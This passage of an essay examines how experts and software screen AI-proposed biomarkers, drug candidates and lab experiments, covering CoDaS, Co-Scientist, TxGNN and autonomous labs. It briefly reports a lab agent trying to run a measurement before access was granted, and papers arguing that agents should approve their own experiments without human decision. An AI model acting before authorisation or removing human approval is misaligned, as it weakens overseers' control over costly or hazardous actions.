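CoDaS, a system from Google and several universities and hospitals, is a detailed example of how the filter can work. It looks for biomarkers in smartwatch and phone data. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran it on two datasets about depression and one about insulin resistance, an early step toward type 2 diabetes. Its candidates included night-to-night variation in sleep duration for depression and daily steps divided by resting heart rate for insulin resistance.

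Language-model agents suggest the candidates. Ordinary code runs the statistics and gives the agents only summaries of the results. Each candidate that looks promising then goes through eleven checks.

| Check | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Held-out confirmation | Does the association have the same direction in participants set aside earlier? |
| Permutation | Is it stronger than chance, judging by 1,000 copies of the data with the outcomes shuffled? |
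| Bootstrap stability | Does its 95% confidence interval, from 1,000 random resamples, exclude zero? |
| Leave-one-out | Does its direction survive the removal of any single participant? |
| Subgroup consistency | Does it hold in each half of the group? |
| Method triangulation | Do other ways of calculating a correlation agree? |
| Construct validity (hard gate) | Is the correlation with the outcome too strong to be believable, usually above 0.85? |
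| Confounding sensitivity | Does it survive adjustment for demographics and earlier biomarkers? |
| Construct independence (hard gate) | Does the candidate contain components that closely track the outcome? |
| Interval consistency (hard gate) | Do the estimate and the middle of its confidence interval have the same sign? |
| Discriminative signal | For yes-or-no outcomes, does it separate the groups at least slightly better than chance? |

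CoDaS rejects any candidate that fails a hard gate or all of the first three checks, however well it does otherwise. To be labelled "screened", a candidate must pass at least 70% of the checks that apply to it, including held-out confirmation, permutation, bootstrap stability and interval consistency. Candidates that pass 40–70%, or that have only a marginal effect, become "conditional", and the rest are rejected. In the larger depression dataset, this process cut 145 measures to 34. One rejected measure was the variation in how often people unlocked their phones each hour. Its correlation with depression was statistically significant but, at 0.059, far too small to be useful.

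Passing ten checks is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations, because several checks reuse the same participants and a candidate that passes one tends to pass the others. Kim and colleagues also did not register the checks in advance. They describe the set as a structured audit whose results still need confirmation in new patients.

### When CoDaS consults an expert

CoDaS is designed to ask an expert for help in three situations. The first is a plausibility gap, when a candidate predicts the outcome better than expected but nothing similar appears in the literature. CoDaS is then supposed to pause and ask a medical professional how to interpret it. The second is a conflict between a substantial finding and established medical knowledge. The third is when several rounds of searching have brought no improvement, so that the expert can suggest new ways to combine the measurements.

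These triggers direct experts' time to surprising results, but they would not have caught a candidate like HDL cholesterol, which predicted heart disease about as well as doctors expected, had been studied extensively and contradicted nothing. To catch mistakes that fit expectations, experts need to review either every candidate or a random sample of the unsurprising ones.

During these consultations, experts are not allowed to see raw data, measures of the model's performance or its predictions for individual participants. They can comment on mechanisms and plausibility and give general guidance on the analysis. An expert who knew which measurements scored well could, even unconsciously, recommend similar ones. The final score would then partly reflect the expert's knowledge of the answers.

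This rule makes sense for someone helping to build a candidate. Someone deciding whether to pay for a follow-up study needs to know how strong the association is, since a real but tiny effect may not be worth pursuing. The twelve clinicians who later rated CoDaS's candidates did see effect sizes. A team that wants clinicians both to help build candidates and to approve them should use different people for each task, and give the approvers effect sizes from participants whose data were not used to develop the candidate.

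CoDaS also lacks an approval gate. Expert feedback is optional, and in the runs that Kim and colleagues report, it came after the discovery phase, with no laboratory or clinical work waiting on it.

### The case of squared glucose

In the insulin-resistance data, one candidate, the square of the participant's blood glucose, passed 10 of the 11 checks and greatly improved the model's predictions.

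The outcome was HOMA-IR, a standard estimate of insulin resistance:

HOMA-IR = fasting glucose (mmol/L) × fasting insulin (mU/L) / 22.5

Anything calculated from fasting glucose will predict HOMA-IR, because glucose is part of the HOMA-IR formula. CoDaS had excluded glucose for this reason, but squaring it produced a new variable with a new name. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so squared glucose ranks the participants exactly as glucose does. Statisticians call this leakage, because the data used to make the prediction contain part of the answer.

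Most of the checks could not detect the problem because they test whether an association is real and stable, and this one was. It would have appeared in new participants, in either half of the group and by any method of calculation, but doctors would still have learned nothing new from it.

In CoDaS, two agents debate each leading candidate. The Defender argued for keeping squared glucose because of its ten passes and its large contribution to the predictions. The Critic objected that it restated an excluded variable, and the Orchestrator, the agent in charge, rejected the feature. When Kim and colleagues switched off both the debate and the analysis that looks for overlap with excluded variables, features of this kind let the model explain 96% of the variation in HOMA-IR, compared with 39% for the full system.

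The debate between agents may deserve only part of the credit, because a simple rule could have removed the candidate without it. The overlap analysis is a fixed calculation that flags any candidate whose correlation with an excluded variable exceeds 0.85, and squared glucose has a rank correlation of 1 with glucose. A person who knew the formula for HOMA-IR would also have spotted the problem from the candidate's name alone.

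Partial overlap is harder to catch. The top candidate biomarker for depression was variation in sleep duration, and the questionnaire that measured depression includes a question about sleep. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate may partly duplicate that question. It passed because its correlation with the depression score was only 0.25, well below the 0.85 limit. Lowering the limit enough to catch it would also remove many good biomarkers, so someone has to read the questionnaire and judge how much the overlap matters.

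### Approval per experiment, per batch or per project

A gate can require approval for each experiment, for a batch of experiments within set limits, or once for a whole project. The choice matters in a laboratory like the one OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran together. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells, robots mixed them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six months the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record.

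The twelve clinicians who rated CoDaS's candidates completed 204 reviews in about 25 hours, or roughly seven minutes per review. At that pace, one person would have needed about 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work, to approve every recipe separately. Approving each plate would have taken about 59 hours, and approving each of the six rounds would have taken less than an hour in total.

People set the objective, and software checked each design. The software enforced the plate layout, controls, number of repeats and permitted volumes so that the robots could run the experiment, but it did not assess whether the experiment was worth doing. GPT-5 could use only the ingredients that staff stocked, and when it proposed new ones, staff decided which to buy. Approving the project as a whole seems adequate here, because a bad recipe wasted a few drops of liquid and could not hurt a patient.

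A chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto placed its approval gate before a whole batch of measurements. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, had an AI agent decide the order in which to analyse 28 small reactions that might produce a dye. A researcher first approved the goal, the method, the samples the agent could use and the maximum number of measurements, then separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent needed no further permission within those limits. During one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

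Software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Only one was an attempt to run a measurement before the researcher had switched on access. The others were practical problems such as duplicate requests and a busy instrument. These checks worked, but people still got around the approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving the batch, the researcher raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The software could not amend an approved batch, so someone wrote the new number directly into the record, outside the approval step. The agent had also submitted 11 measurements before the researcher approved the batch, and these did not count towards the limit.

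Raising the limit did no harm in this case, but a gate needs an official way to change an approval, because people under time pressure will otherwise work around it. Liu and colleagues add that their checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous, and that nobody used the emergency stop during the work.

The size of the limit can also change how an agent searches. When Liu and colleagues replayed the stored results with a tight limit, the agent typically reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement. When it was allowed to measure all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction at its 21st. They tried the larger limit only once, so this could be chance, but it suggests that approvers should consider how a high limit might affect the search.

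Some researchers want no human decision at this point. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that in a laboratory run by agents, the agent itself must judge whether a proposed experiment is feasible, useful and informative. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for such a choice. In words, the program picks the experiment with the highest value of

expected benefit + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

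The Greek letters are weights that someone has to choose, and a program with a low κ will let through risks that a physician would refuse. Approving such a project therefore largely means approving the weights and how the program estimates each term.

The argument for letting the agent choose is convincing for thousands of cheap, similar measurements. A clinician has nothing useful to add about the volume of liquid in each well, and waiting for a person would leave the equipment idle. The argument is much weaker for choosing a drug target, because a clinician may know that patients would never accept the treatment. A sensible arrangement is for experts to approve the target once and let software choose doses and repeats within limits, with a new approval before any move from cells to animals.

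### The gate as a screening test

Reviewers sort candidates much as a medical test sorts patients, so the same arithmetic applies. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, meaning that they would succeed in the experiment. Let s be the share of valid candidates that reviewers approve, and t the share of invalid ones that they reject. The hit rate among approved candidates is

p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − t))

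In a hypothetical example, a program proposes 100 targets, 5 of which are valid, and a reviewer correctly judges 70% of the valid targets and 70% of the invalid ones. On average, the reviewer approves 3.5 of the 5 valid targets and 28.5 of the 95 invalid ones, so about 11% of the 32 approved targets are valid. Most approved targets would still fail, just as most positive test results can be wrong when a disease is rare.

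Testing a protein costs about $1,400, according to *Supporting Medicinal Chemists in Iterative Hypothesis Generation for Drug Target Identification* (Jeon, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2025). The table compares four policies and excludes the cost of the review.

| Policy | Candidates tested | Valid ones found | Hit rate | Laboratory cost per valid target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything | 100 | 5 | 5% | $28,000 |
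| One reviewer | 32 | 3.5 | 11% | $12,800 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 11 | 2.45 | 22% | $6,300 |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 53 | 4.55 | 9% | $16,300 |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a target doubles the hit rate but rejects about half of the valid ones. Letting either reviewer approve a target keeps nearly all of the valid ones and still avoids almost half of the tests.

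The rows for two reviewers assume that their errors are independent. Two specialists who trained in the same field and read the same journals will often be wrong about the same candidates. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.5, 22 candidates would receive both approvals, and only 14% of those would be valid. A second reviewer from a different discipline, even a slightly less accurate one, may therefore add more than one who shares the first reviewer's background.

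Reviewers also cost money. At the CoDaS clinicians' pace and an assumed $200 an hour, each review would cost about $25, which adds only $700 to the cost of each valid target found by a single reviewer. But those clinicians were filling in a short form about a biomarker. Reading a full file on a new drug target might take two hours and cost $400, and the total per valid target would then be about $24,200, not far below the $28,000 for testing everything. With a test that costs c, a review lowers the cost per valid target only if it costs less than

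c × (1 − p) × (s + t − 1)

With these numbers, the limit is $532 per candidate. For reviewers who do no better than a coin toss, s + t = 1 and the limit is zero. They would leave the hit rate at 5% and reject half of the valid targets.

### When testing everything is better

The gate also rejects some valid targets, so a low cost per valid target is not always the right goal. In the example with one reviewer, the 68 rejected candidates include 1.5 valid ones. Testing all 68 would cost $95,200, or about $63,500 for each extra valid target. The laboratory should therefore test every candidate if a valid target is worth more than $63,500, only the approved candidates if it is worth between $12,800 and $63,500, and none if it is worth less than $12,800.

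A drug company would pay far more than $63,500 for a target that was sure to lead to a successful drug. Passing a $1,400 experiment provides much less assurance, but the figures still suggest that reviewers should be lenient when the first test is cheap. A strict gate is easier to justify when the experiment is expensive. If each test were a $500,000 programme of animal studies, finding a valid target would cost about $4.6 million among the approved candidates and about $22.7 million among the rejected ones. A reviewer might therefore sensibly approve a gene for a cell experiment and later refuse to send it on to animal studies, even if the evidence had not changed.

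Often, however, the laboratory cannot test every candidate. If it has room for 33 tests and the program can supply as many candidates as needed, it could collect 300 and require two independent approvals for each. About 33 would pass, and about 7 of those would be valid, whereas 33 candidates approved by a single reviewer would include fewer than 4 valid ones. Requiring two approvals still rejects half of the valid targets, but this matters less when the program can supply more. For a rare disease with only 20 plausible candidates, losing half of the valid ones could mean losing the only treatment.

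Experimental results can also be wrong. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90% of valid candidates and 90% of invalid ones. Testing all 100 candidates would produce 14 positive results, of which only 4.5 would be correct. Testing the 32 that one reviewer approved would produce 6, of which about 3 would be correct. A positive result is therefore more likely to be correct after a review, which is useful if the next stage is expensive.

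All of this depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and a laboratory that tests only approved candidates cannot measure that accuracy. It could do so by also testing a random sample of the rejected candidates, but this would take many rounds. With the numbers above, a sample of ten would cost $14,000 and have only about a 20% chance of including a valid target, so the laboratory would have to combine results across rounds to tell whether its reviewers were too strict.

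## Clinicians' ratings of AI proposals

Measuring reviewers' accuracy in the laboratory is very expensive, so researchers usually give clinicians a form for rating a batch of AI proposals and report the ratings instead.

Five panels scored the output of Co-Scientist, CoDaS or TxGNN, a program that matches existing drugs to diseases. Only two consisted entirely of clinicians.

| Panel | What they judged | Compared with |
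|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: nine haematologist-oncologists from one institution | 78 proposals to use existing drugs against cancer | Nothing |
| Co-Scientist: life scientists | Answers to 11 research goals | Answers from three other AI models |
| CoDaS: 12 clinicians | Candidate biomarkers, in 204 reviews | Candidates with other confidence levels |
| CoDaS: 15 experts | Whole research reports | Reports from other AI systems |
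| TxGNN: 12 clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists | 16 drug-disease predictions | Predictions without an explanation |

In none of these cases did the scores decide which experiments took place.

### One oncologist's exclusions

By the time the nine oncologists saw Co-Scientist's cancer proposals, software and then a single oncologist had already thinned them out.

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist consider approved drugs for 34 types of cancer. It gave 1,778 of 40,696 drug-cancer pairings (4%) at least 4 points out of 5. Experts reviewed only pairings that met this threshold and also scored at least 0.99 in DepMap, a public database that estimates how likely a cancer cell is to die without a given gene. The DepMap test admits genes that nearly every cell needs, so it can favour drugs that would poison healthy tissue along with the tumour. Gottweis and colleagues used it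 only as a quick sanity check.

One oncologist then read the remaining proposals and removed those that seemed clinically implausible or unlikely to lead to a treatment, as well as any outside the raters' expertise. The oncologist's main grounds for exclusion were:

1. The way the drug works does not fit the biology of the tumour.
2. The body absorbs, distributes or clears the drug in a way that makes it unsuitable for treating cancer.
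3. Earlier patients suffered prohibitive side effects.
4. Patients on the drug appeared to live longer only because it helped doctors to manage complications, and it did not attack the cancer itself.
5. There is too little laboratory evidence that the drug harms tumours at concentrations a patient's body can reach.

The fourth of these removed pamidronate, a drug that strengthens bone. In observational studies, patients whose cancer had spread to their bones did better if they took pamidronate, so a program that searches for drugs associated with better outcomes will find it. The association is real, but the patients did better mainly because they had fewer fractures, less compression of the spinal cord and less bone pain that needed radiation, not because the drug was treating the tumour. An oncologist who prescribes pamidronate knows what it is for and can quickly recognise the mistake.

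The fifth ground is more debatable because it counts against any idea that nobody has tried. When experts later chose leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist's second list, they applied nearly the opposite rule and looked for drugs with no previous laboratory or clinical data in that disease. KIRA6, the compound that did best in that test, might well have failed the earlier screen. The choice of cerivastatin for cell experiments also fits poorly with the third ground, given why its manufacturer withdrew it. A team can reasonably be stricter about what it shows to a panel than about what it tests in cells, but it should then say which standard it applied.

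Removing weak proposals before clinicians rate the rest raises the ratings. Suppose a system writes 200 proposals, half of them sound, and raters approve 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the others. They would approve 65% overall. If a doctor first removed 80 of the 100 unsound proposals and, by mistake, 10 of the sound ones, the same raters would approve 81% of what remained, although the system had not improved. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may partly explain their favourable ratings. The ratings therefore apply to Co-Scientist's proposals after screening by an oncologist, and a hospital that used the system alone should expect worse proposals.

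The screening was also imperfect. One of the three proposals that Gottweis and colleagues publish as examples is to treat acute myeloid leukaemia with givosiran, a drug for acute hepatic porphyria, a rare liver disease. Givosiran silences the gene for an enzyme that cells need to make haem, and some leukaemias seem to depend on making a lot of it. The mechanism is plausible, but givosiran's developers attached a sugar to it that liver cells take up, so very little of the drug would reach leukaemia cells in the bone marrow. That is a strong objection on the second ground, and the proposal discusses the liver only as a possible site of side effects. A pharmacologist would probably have caught this, which is a good reason to have one on the panel.

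### What the 15 questions measured

The nine raters averaged 6.7 years of clinical experience. The first version of the paper, from 2025, described six raters averaging eight years, so older accounts of the study give those figures. In the later version, Gottweis and colleagues divided the nine into two groups that scored the same 78 proposals.

Six of the nine clinicians specialised in cancers of the digestive system, breast, chest, female reproductive organs, or urinary and male reproductive organs. The other three were general haematologist-oncologists, who would have been best suited to judge the 13 leukaemia proposals. Another 15 proposals concerned melanoma or cancers of the head and neck, which none of the listed specialties covers. General oncologists treat these cancers, but the panel had no obvious specialist for about a fifth of the proposals.

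Co-Scientist wrote each proposal as a Specific Aims page, the opening summary of a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health. Each page describes the disease, the unmet need, the proposed solution and the planned experiments. Clinical researchers know this format well, which makes proposals easier to compare. The format is also designed to persuade, and language models imitate it easily.

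For each page, the raters marked their agreement with 15 statements on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Five statements dealt with significance, such as whether the proposal addressed an unmet need, had a rigorous rationale and stayed within its evidence. The other ten dealt with rigour and feasibility, covering the clarity of the aims, the path to clinical use, the endpoints, the laboratory experiments, factual accuracy, originality and the quality of the writing. Gottweis and colleagues asked the raters to focus on clinical relevance and the potential to help patients, and to ignore clinical trial design.

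The statements did not cover whether the drug would probably work, whether the rater would want a patient to receive it, or whether a laboratory should test it. Side effects appeared only in a statement about whether the laboratory experiments would be informative. Several other statements were easy to agree with. For example, almost any advanced cancer has an unmet need, regardless of the proposed drug. One statement combined originality with precise terminology and avoiding vague language, so a rater who found a page clear but unoriginal had no good answer. Agreement was favourable on every statement, so a tired or polite rater who ticked "Agree" throughout would have made the system look good.

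Both groups gave mostly favourable answers on all 15 statements, but these answers don't guarantee that a proposal is sound. One published example proposed treating colon cancer with selinexor, a drug for blood cancers. Its rater chose "Strongly Agree" seven times and "Agree" eight times. The proposed pilot study would give rising doses of selinexor to mice carrying human tumours in a "single-arm" design, with no untreated mice for comparison. Tumours grow at different speeds, so this would be a poor way to find out whether the drug slows them. The rater still agreed that the laboratory experiments would be meaningful.

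Another page proposed lapatinib, a breast cancer drug, for colon cancers that make too much of the protein HER2. Its rater strongly agreed with 11 statements, agreed with three and was neutral about the laboratory experiments. The rater also strongly agreed on originality and terminology. But an Italian trial had already given lapatinib, together with trastuzumab, to patients with HER2-positive colorectal cancer and published its results in 2016. In 2023, American regulators approved a different pair of drugs for much the same patients, which reduces the unmet need. The earlier trial supports Co-Scientist's reasoning but shows that the idea was not new, which matters to a laboratory deciding where to spend money.

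### Agreement between raters

The two groups' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.745. This statistic compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. The correlation is high for judgements of this kind and makes it unlikely that the raters answered at random.

A correlation says nothing about whether the raters used the same standard. If one doctor gives three candidates 5, 4 and 3 points and another gives them 3, 2 and 1, their correlation is perfect. Yet if a candidate needs 3 points for approval, the first doctor approves all three and the second approves only one. For an approval gate, it is more useful to know how often two reviewers reach the same verdict, after allowing for luck. Cohen's kappa measures this:

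κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Plain agreement is a poor guide when almost all the ratings are favourable, as they were for Co-Scientist, because doctors who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. If two doctors each approve 90% of proposals at random, they will agree on 82% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which most statisticians would call moderate.

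Groups also agree with each other more than individuals do, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation R between the averages of two groups of k raters, if the correlation between two single raters is r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If each group's score for a proposal was an average over four or five doctors, an R of 0.745 implies that r, the value for individual doctors, was only about 0.4. If only one doctor in each group scored each proposal, the value for individual doctors is 0.745 itself. The difference matters to a laboratory that has only one reviewer per candidate.

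Reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. All nine oncologists worked at one institution, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that local habits of practice may have shaped their ratings. A team cannot tell from ratings alone whether the candidates its reviewers agree are promising will later succeed.

Gottweis and colleagues developed the form with two oncologists and describe it as a pilot. They say that turning it into a validated instrument would require formal tests of whether different raters agree, whether the same rater gives the same marks twice, and whether the marks correspond to established benchmarks.

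### Valid biomarkers that doctors would not use

The 12 clinicians who rated CoDaS's candidate biomarkers answered questions closer to a real decision. Besides validity, they judged how practical each candidate would be to measure, what it would add to existing biomarkers, whether it would influence their advice, and how confident they would be in acting on it. They completed 204 reviews, an average of 17 each.

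Kim and colleagues found that clinicians tended to rate candidates as more valid when CoDaS had assigned them higher confidence after its statistical checks (correlation 0.67, p = 0.005). Those figures imply about 16 data points, so the calculation probably compared candidates rather than individual reviews. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9.

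The match is weaker evidence than it appears because CoDaS downgrades candidates with marginal effects, and the clinicians could see the effect sizes. A clinician who simply trusted larger effects would have agreed with CoDaS without using any medical knowledge. To find out what clinicians add, researchers could hide the effect sizes from half of them, or include candidates, such as squared glucose, that have strong statistics but an obvious medical flaw.

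The clinicians gave lower ratings to added clinical value and to their confidence in acting on the candidates. The small sizes of the effects may explain these ratings. In the larger depression dataset, the correlation between variation in sleep duration and the depression score was 0.252, or about 6% of the variation in the scores' ranking. In a smaller group of students, variation in the time of falling asleep had a correlation of only 0.126, or less than 2%. Adding CoDaS's features to a model that already used demographic information raised the share of variation it explained by 4 percentage points for depression and 2 for insulin resistance.

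A doctor also has good alternatives to these candidates. The depression score came from an eight-question questionnaire that a patient can complete in a few minutes, so a doctor has little reason to estimate it from a month of smartwatch data. Steps divided by resting heart rate did better, correlating with insulin resistance at −0.374. But a doctor would mostly learn from it that unfit people are more insulin resistant, and would advise them to exercise anyway. These candidates might still be useful for monitoring people between appointments or finding people who never see a doctor, but that would be a different context of use, which someone would have to test separately.

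This split between validity and usefulness is the most informative result in any of the rating studies. The clinicians accepted that some associations were probably real but doubted that they would use them, so they were not giving every question the same mark because the proposals were well written. Had they rated only validity, they would have appeared to endorse the candidates. A review form should therefore have separate questions about validity and usefulness, and the answers should not be averaged. CoDaS also assesses the two separately, and it keeps candidates that are statistically sound but rank low for usefulness as hypotheses for later studies.

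Clinicians raised the same objection to brain scans in interviews for another system. Zhao, Gu and Fang (2026), in *Brain AI Scientist*, spoke to four people who work in psychiatry, mental-health care and brain imaging, with about nine to more than 30 years of experience. They doubted the value of functional MRI, which maps brain activity, because it is expensive and complex and a doctor cannot tell from the scan what to do. They also pointed out that differences between groups of patients are a poor guide to any one patient.

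Zhao and colleagues built their system in response. It takes one patient's scan and medical record, proposes affected brain regions and biomarkers, searches the literature for support and suggests treatments. For a ten-year-old boy with autism, it proposed 37 anatomical hypotheses, kept 26 for which it found published support, and derived 65 biomarkers from 90 papers. Literature support is a weak filter here because researchers have published more than 25,000 studies of altered brain connectivity, so a search for almost any region in a common condition will find something.

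The boy's report shows why a clinician needs to read the output. It lists neurofeedback, in which patients watch their own brain activity on a screen and try to change it, under "Preferred options that can be started now". Elsewhere it lists the patient-specific evidence for neurofeedback as "Not specified; requires clinician review". A child psychiatrist would want to resolve that contradiction before discussing the treatment with the family.

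Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 17 autism cases and scored its reports with an AI agent, a model that compares the meanings of texts, and a keyword count. The system did better than GPT-3.5, a 2022 model that is far behind current ones. These automated scores can show that a report mentions evidence, treatments and outcomes, but they cannot replace the CoDaS clinicians' judgements, because a report can contain all the right words and still recommend something no doctor would do.

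### Blinding and rival systems

All 78 pages the oncologists rated came from Co-Scientist. They had no proposals by human researchers, pages from a simpler program or deliberately bad pages to compare them with. If they would have given equally high marks to a competent page about a randomly chosen drug, the ratings are very weak evidence of Co-Scientist's ability to choose drugs.

Gottweis and colleagues state that the experts who scored AI output did not know which model had written each hypothesis. This helps prevent bias when experts compare models, but it matters little when there is only one. The oncologists could also have guessed that an AI had written the proposals, since the form asked about hallucinations. Experts may rate a proposal differently when they believe it came from an AI, so a fair test would mix AI and human proposals in the same format.

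In the test with 11 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues asked the life scientists who had written the goals to rank answers from Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), without knowing which system had produced each answer. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Random ranking would give an average of about 2.5, so the advantage is small and could easily be due to chance. On five-point scales, the experts rated Co-Scientist's answers 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, which is close to the midpoint.

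These ratings look much less favorable than the oncologists'. The two exercises differed in too many ways to establish why, but two reasons seem likely. There is no report that the weakest answers were removed first in the test with research goals, and people who have worked on a problem for years are hard to impress with an answer to it. A laboratory should want its proposed targets reviewed by specialists who have spent their careers on the disease, because they would be similarly demanding.

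Kim and colleagues also ran a blinded comparison in which 15 experts rated whole research reports by CoDaS and rival systems. CoDaS received the highest average marks. The experts were comparing reports, and a report can be thorough, well organised and accurate about its limits while describing a biomarker that no clinic would use. People sometimes quote this result alongside the 12 clinicians' ratings as if both panels had endorsed the biomarkers. The experts' marks are relevant to choosing software to write up an analysis, but they should carry almost no weight in deciding whether to pay for a follow-up study of variation in sleep.

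### Predictions with known answers

The TxGNN panel is unusual because the researchers knew which predictions were right. Kexin Huang and colleagues described the program in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (2024). TxGNN searches a knowledge graph for drugs that might treat a disease, including diseases with no treatment, and can display the chain of links that led to each prediction. For example, a chain might run from the drug to a protein it blocks, then to a biological process, and then to the disease.

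Huang and colleagues showed 16 predictions, 12 of them correct, to 12 clinicians, clinical researchers and pharmacists. Sometimes the participants saw only the prediction, and sometimes they also saw the chain of links behind it. When they saw the chain, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a good evidence file helps people judge a candidate. But three-quarters of the predictions were correct, so a participant who believed every prediction would have scored 75%. An explanation that only made people more trusting could have raised their accuracy in this test and lowered it in a real gate, where most candidates are wrong. The gate formulas also need separate figures for valid candidates (s) and invalid ones (t), and four incorrect predictions per person are very few for estimating t. In a better test, most predictions would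 be wrong, and their explanations would be as fluent as those for the correct ones.

The answers also had to come from existing medical knowledge, so some participants may have remembered them. Any quick test has this problem, because a new prediction can't be checked until somebody does the experiment.

### From a rating to an experiment

The laboratory work on Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs came after the oncologists' favourable ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues describe it as building on that feedback. The ratings, given on a 15-question form, may have encouraged the researchers to go ahead, but they had no direct role in the choice of drugs. Oncologists chose the drugs from the list of 30 in a separate step, mainly because these acted on several biological pathways that matter in relapse and resistance to treatment. Expert review and selection of the leukaemia candidates took roughly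 three hours in total, far less effort than designing the form and analysing the responses.

Medical review has more influence at Every Cure, an American non-profit organisation that looks for new uses of existing drugs. Its software scores about 4,000 drugs against about 18,000 diseases, or roughly 72 million pairs. Its medical team then examines highly ranked pairs and helps decide which ones the organisation pursues. This is selection in the sense used earlier, and unlike ratings on a research form, the team's judgements affect patients.

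A team that spent 600 hours reading at the CoDaS clinicians' pace would get through about 5,000 pairs, less than 0.01% of the total. The software therefore makes nearly all the rejections, so random checks of the pairs it discards are especially worthwhile.

The clinicians described here all rated existing drugs or biomarkers, not new drug targets, so their ratings are a poor guide to how well doctors would judge a new target. An oncologist reading a proposal about lapatinib may have prescribed the drug, and knows its side effects and which patients tolerate it. Nobody had prescribed a drug against TNIK when Insilico's program proposed the protein as a target for lung scarring. Much of the case for or against that target depended on biology that few practising doctors know in detail, so clinicians who rate new targets should focus on clinical relevance.

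For any kind of candidate, a poor rating with a specific reason is often more useful than a good one. The objection to pamidronate identified an error that anyone could then check, and it would have been just as convincing from a single doctor. "Agree" ratings show that experts found nothing they considered seriously wrong in the time they had. Requiring such ratings before spending money on an experiment is reasonable, but many false ideas would pass. For example, most cardiologists would once have given high marks to a proposal to raise HDL cholesterol.

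Testing some low-rated candidates would also show whether ratings predict results, if the laboratory recorded the ratings before the tests. The Co-Scientist study could have tried this, because 13 of its 78 rated proposals concerned the leukaemia that the laboratory went on to study, although 13 would be too few for a firm answer. Suppose a laboratory tested the 20 highest-rated and the 20 lowest-rated candidates from a large batch, at $1,400 each, and six of the first group and two of the second succeeded. The tests would cost $56,000, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if the ratings had no predictive value. For a firm answer, several laboratories would have to use the same rating form and pool their results.

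## Laboratory and trial results for candidates that experts selected

In a few projects, experts have rated AI proposals and also chosen some for testing. Most of the tests used cells or organoids (small lab-grown pieces of tissue), and one candidate has reached a randomised trial in patients.

### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report two rounds of experiments on acute myeloid leukaemia in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the preprint that preceded their journal paper. For the first round, oncologists chose five drugs from the system's top 30: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. They looked especially for effects on inflammation, metabolism and cell growth, and did not exclude drugs that other researchers had already studied in leukaemia.

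Three of the five drugs, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited the leukaemia cells. Binimetinib was very potent, with an IC50 (the concentration that halves the cells' viability) as low as 7 nanomolar.

A leukaemia specialist could have predicted some of these results. Pacritinib blocks FLT3, a protein that signals blood cells to grow, and the MOLM-13 cells in the published results carry a mutation that keeps FLT3 switched on. Doctors already treat patients with FLT3 mutations using other FLT3 inhibitors. Pacritinib's success suggests that the oncologists chose sensibly, but it adds little to what was already known.

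The two statins block the same enzyme, yet only cerivastatin worked. One likely reason is that pravastatin dissolves in water and has trouble entering most cells outside the liver. A laboratory that tested only pravastatin might have wrongly concluded that the enzyme was a bad target for leukaemia.

For the second round, experts chose the three highest-ranked candidates with no earlier data in this leukaemia: nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide. Only KIRA6 worked, and it was much more potent in one cell line (IC50 of 13 nanomolar) than in two others (517 and 817 nanomolar).

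These candidates were also less novel than the selection rule suggests. Co-Scientist rated the KIRA6 idea moderately novel in its own review, because researchers had already explored its intended target, IRE1α, in this leukaemia. Leflunomide blocks DHODH, an enzyme that researchers identified as a leukaemia target in 2016. KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a growth-signalling protein active in some leukaemias, so its success does not establish that IRE1α is a good target.

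The two rounds are too small to show whether candidates with earlier evidence do better. Three of the five candidates with such evidence worked in the first round, and one of the three without it worked in the second. If both kinds of candidate were equally good, the first group would still come out at least this far ahead about half the time.

Killing leukaemia cells in a dish is also an easy test, because many toxic substances, such as bleach, can do it. A useful drug has to kill the cells at a concentration that patients can tolerate, while sparing the healthy marrow cells that make blood. Binimetinib, for example, was very potent in the dish but had brought limited benefit in the earlier phase II trial. Gottweis and colleagues therefore treat the experiments as a quick check before more expensive studies, and they do not claim to have found a treatment.

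### Co-Scientist's liver targets and a scientist's

The liver fibrosis work is more informative because it included targets that a person had chosen. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, led it. His team asked Co-Scientist about epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence.

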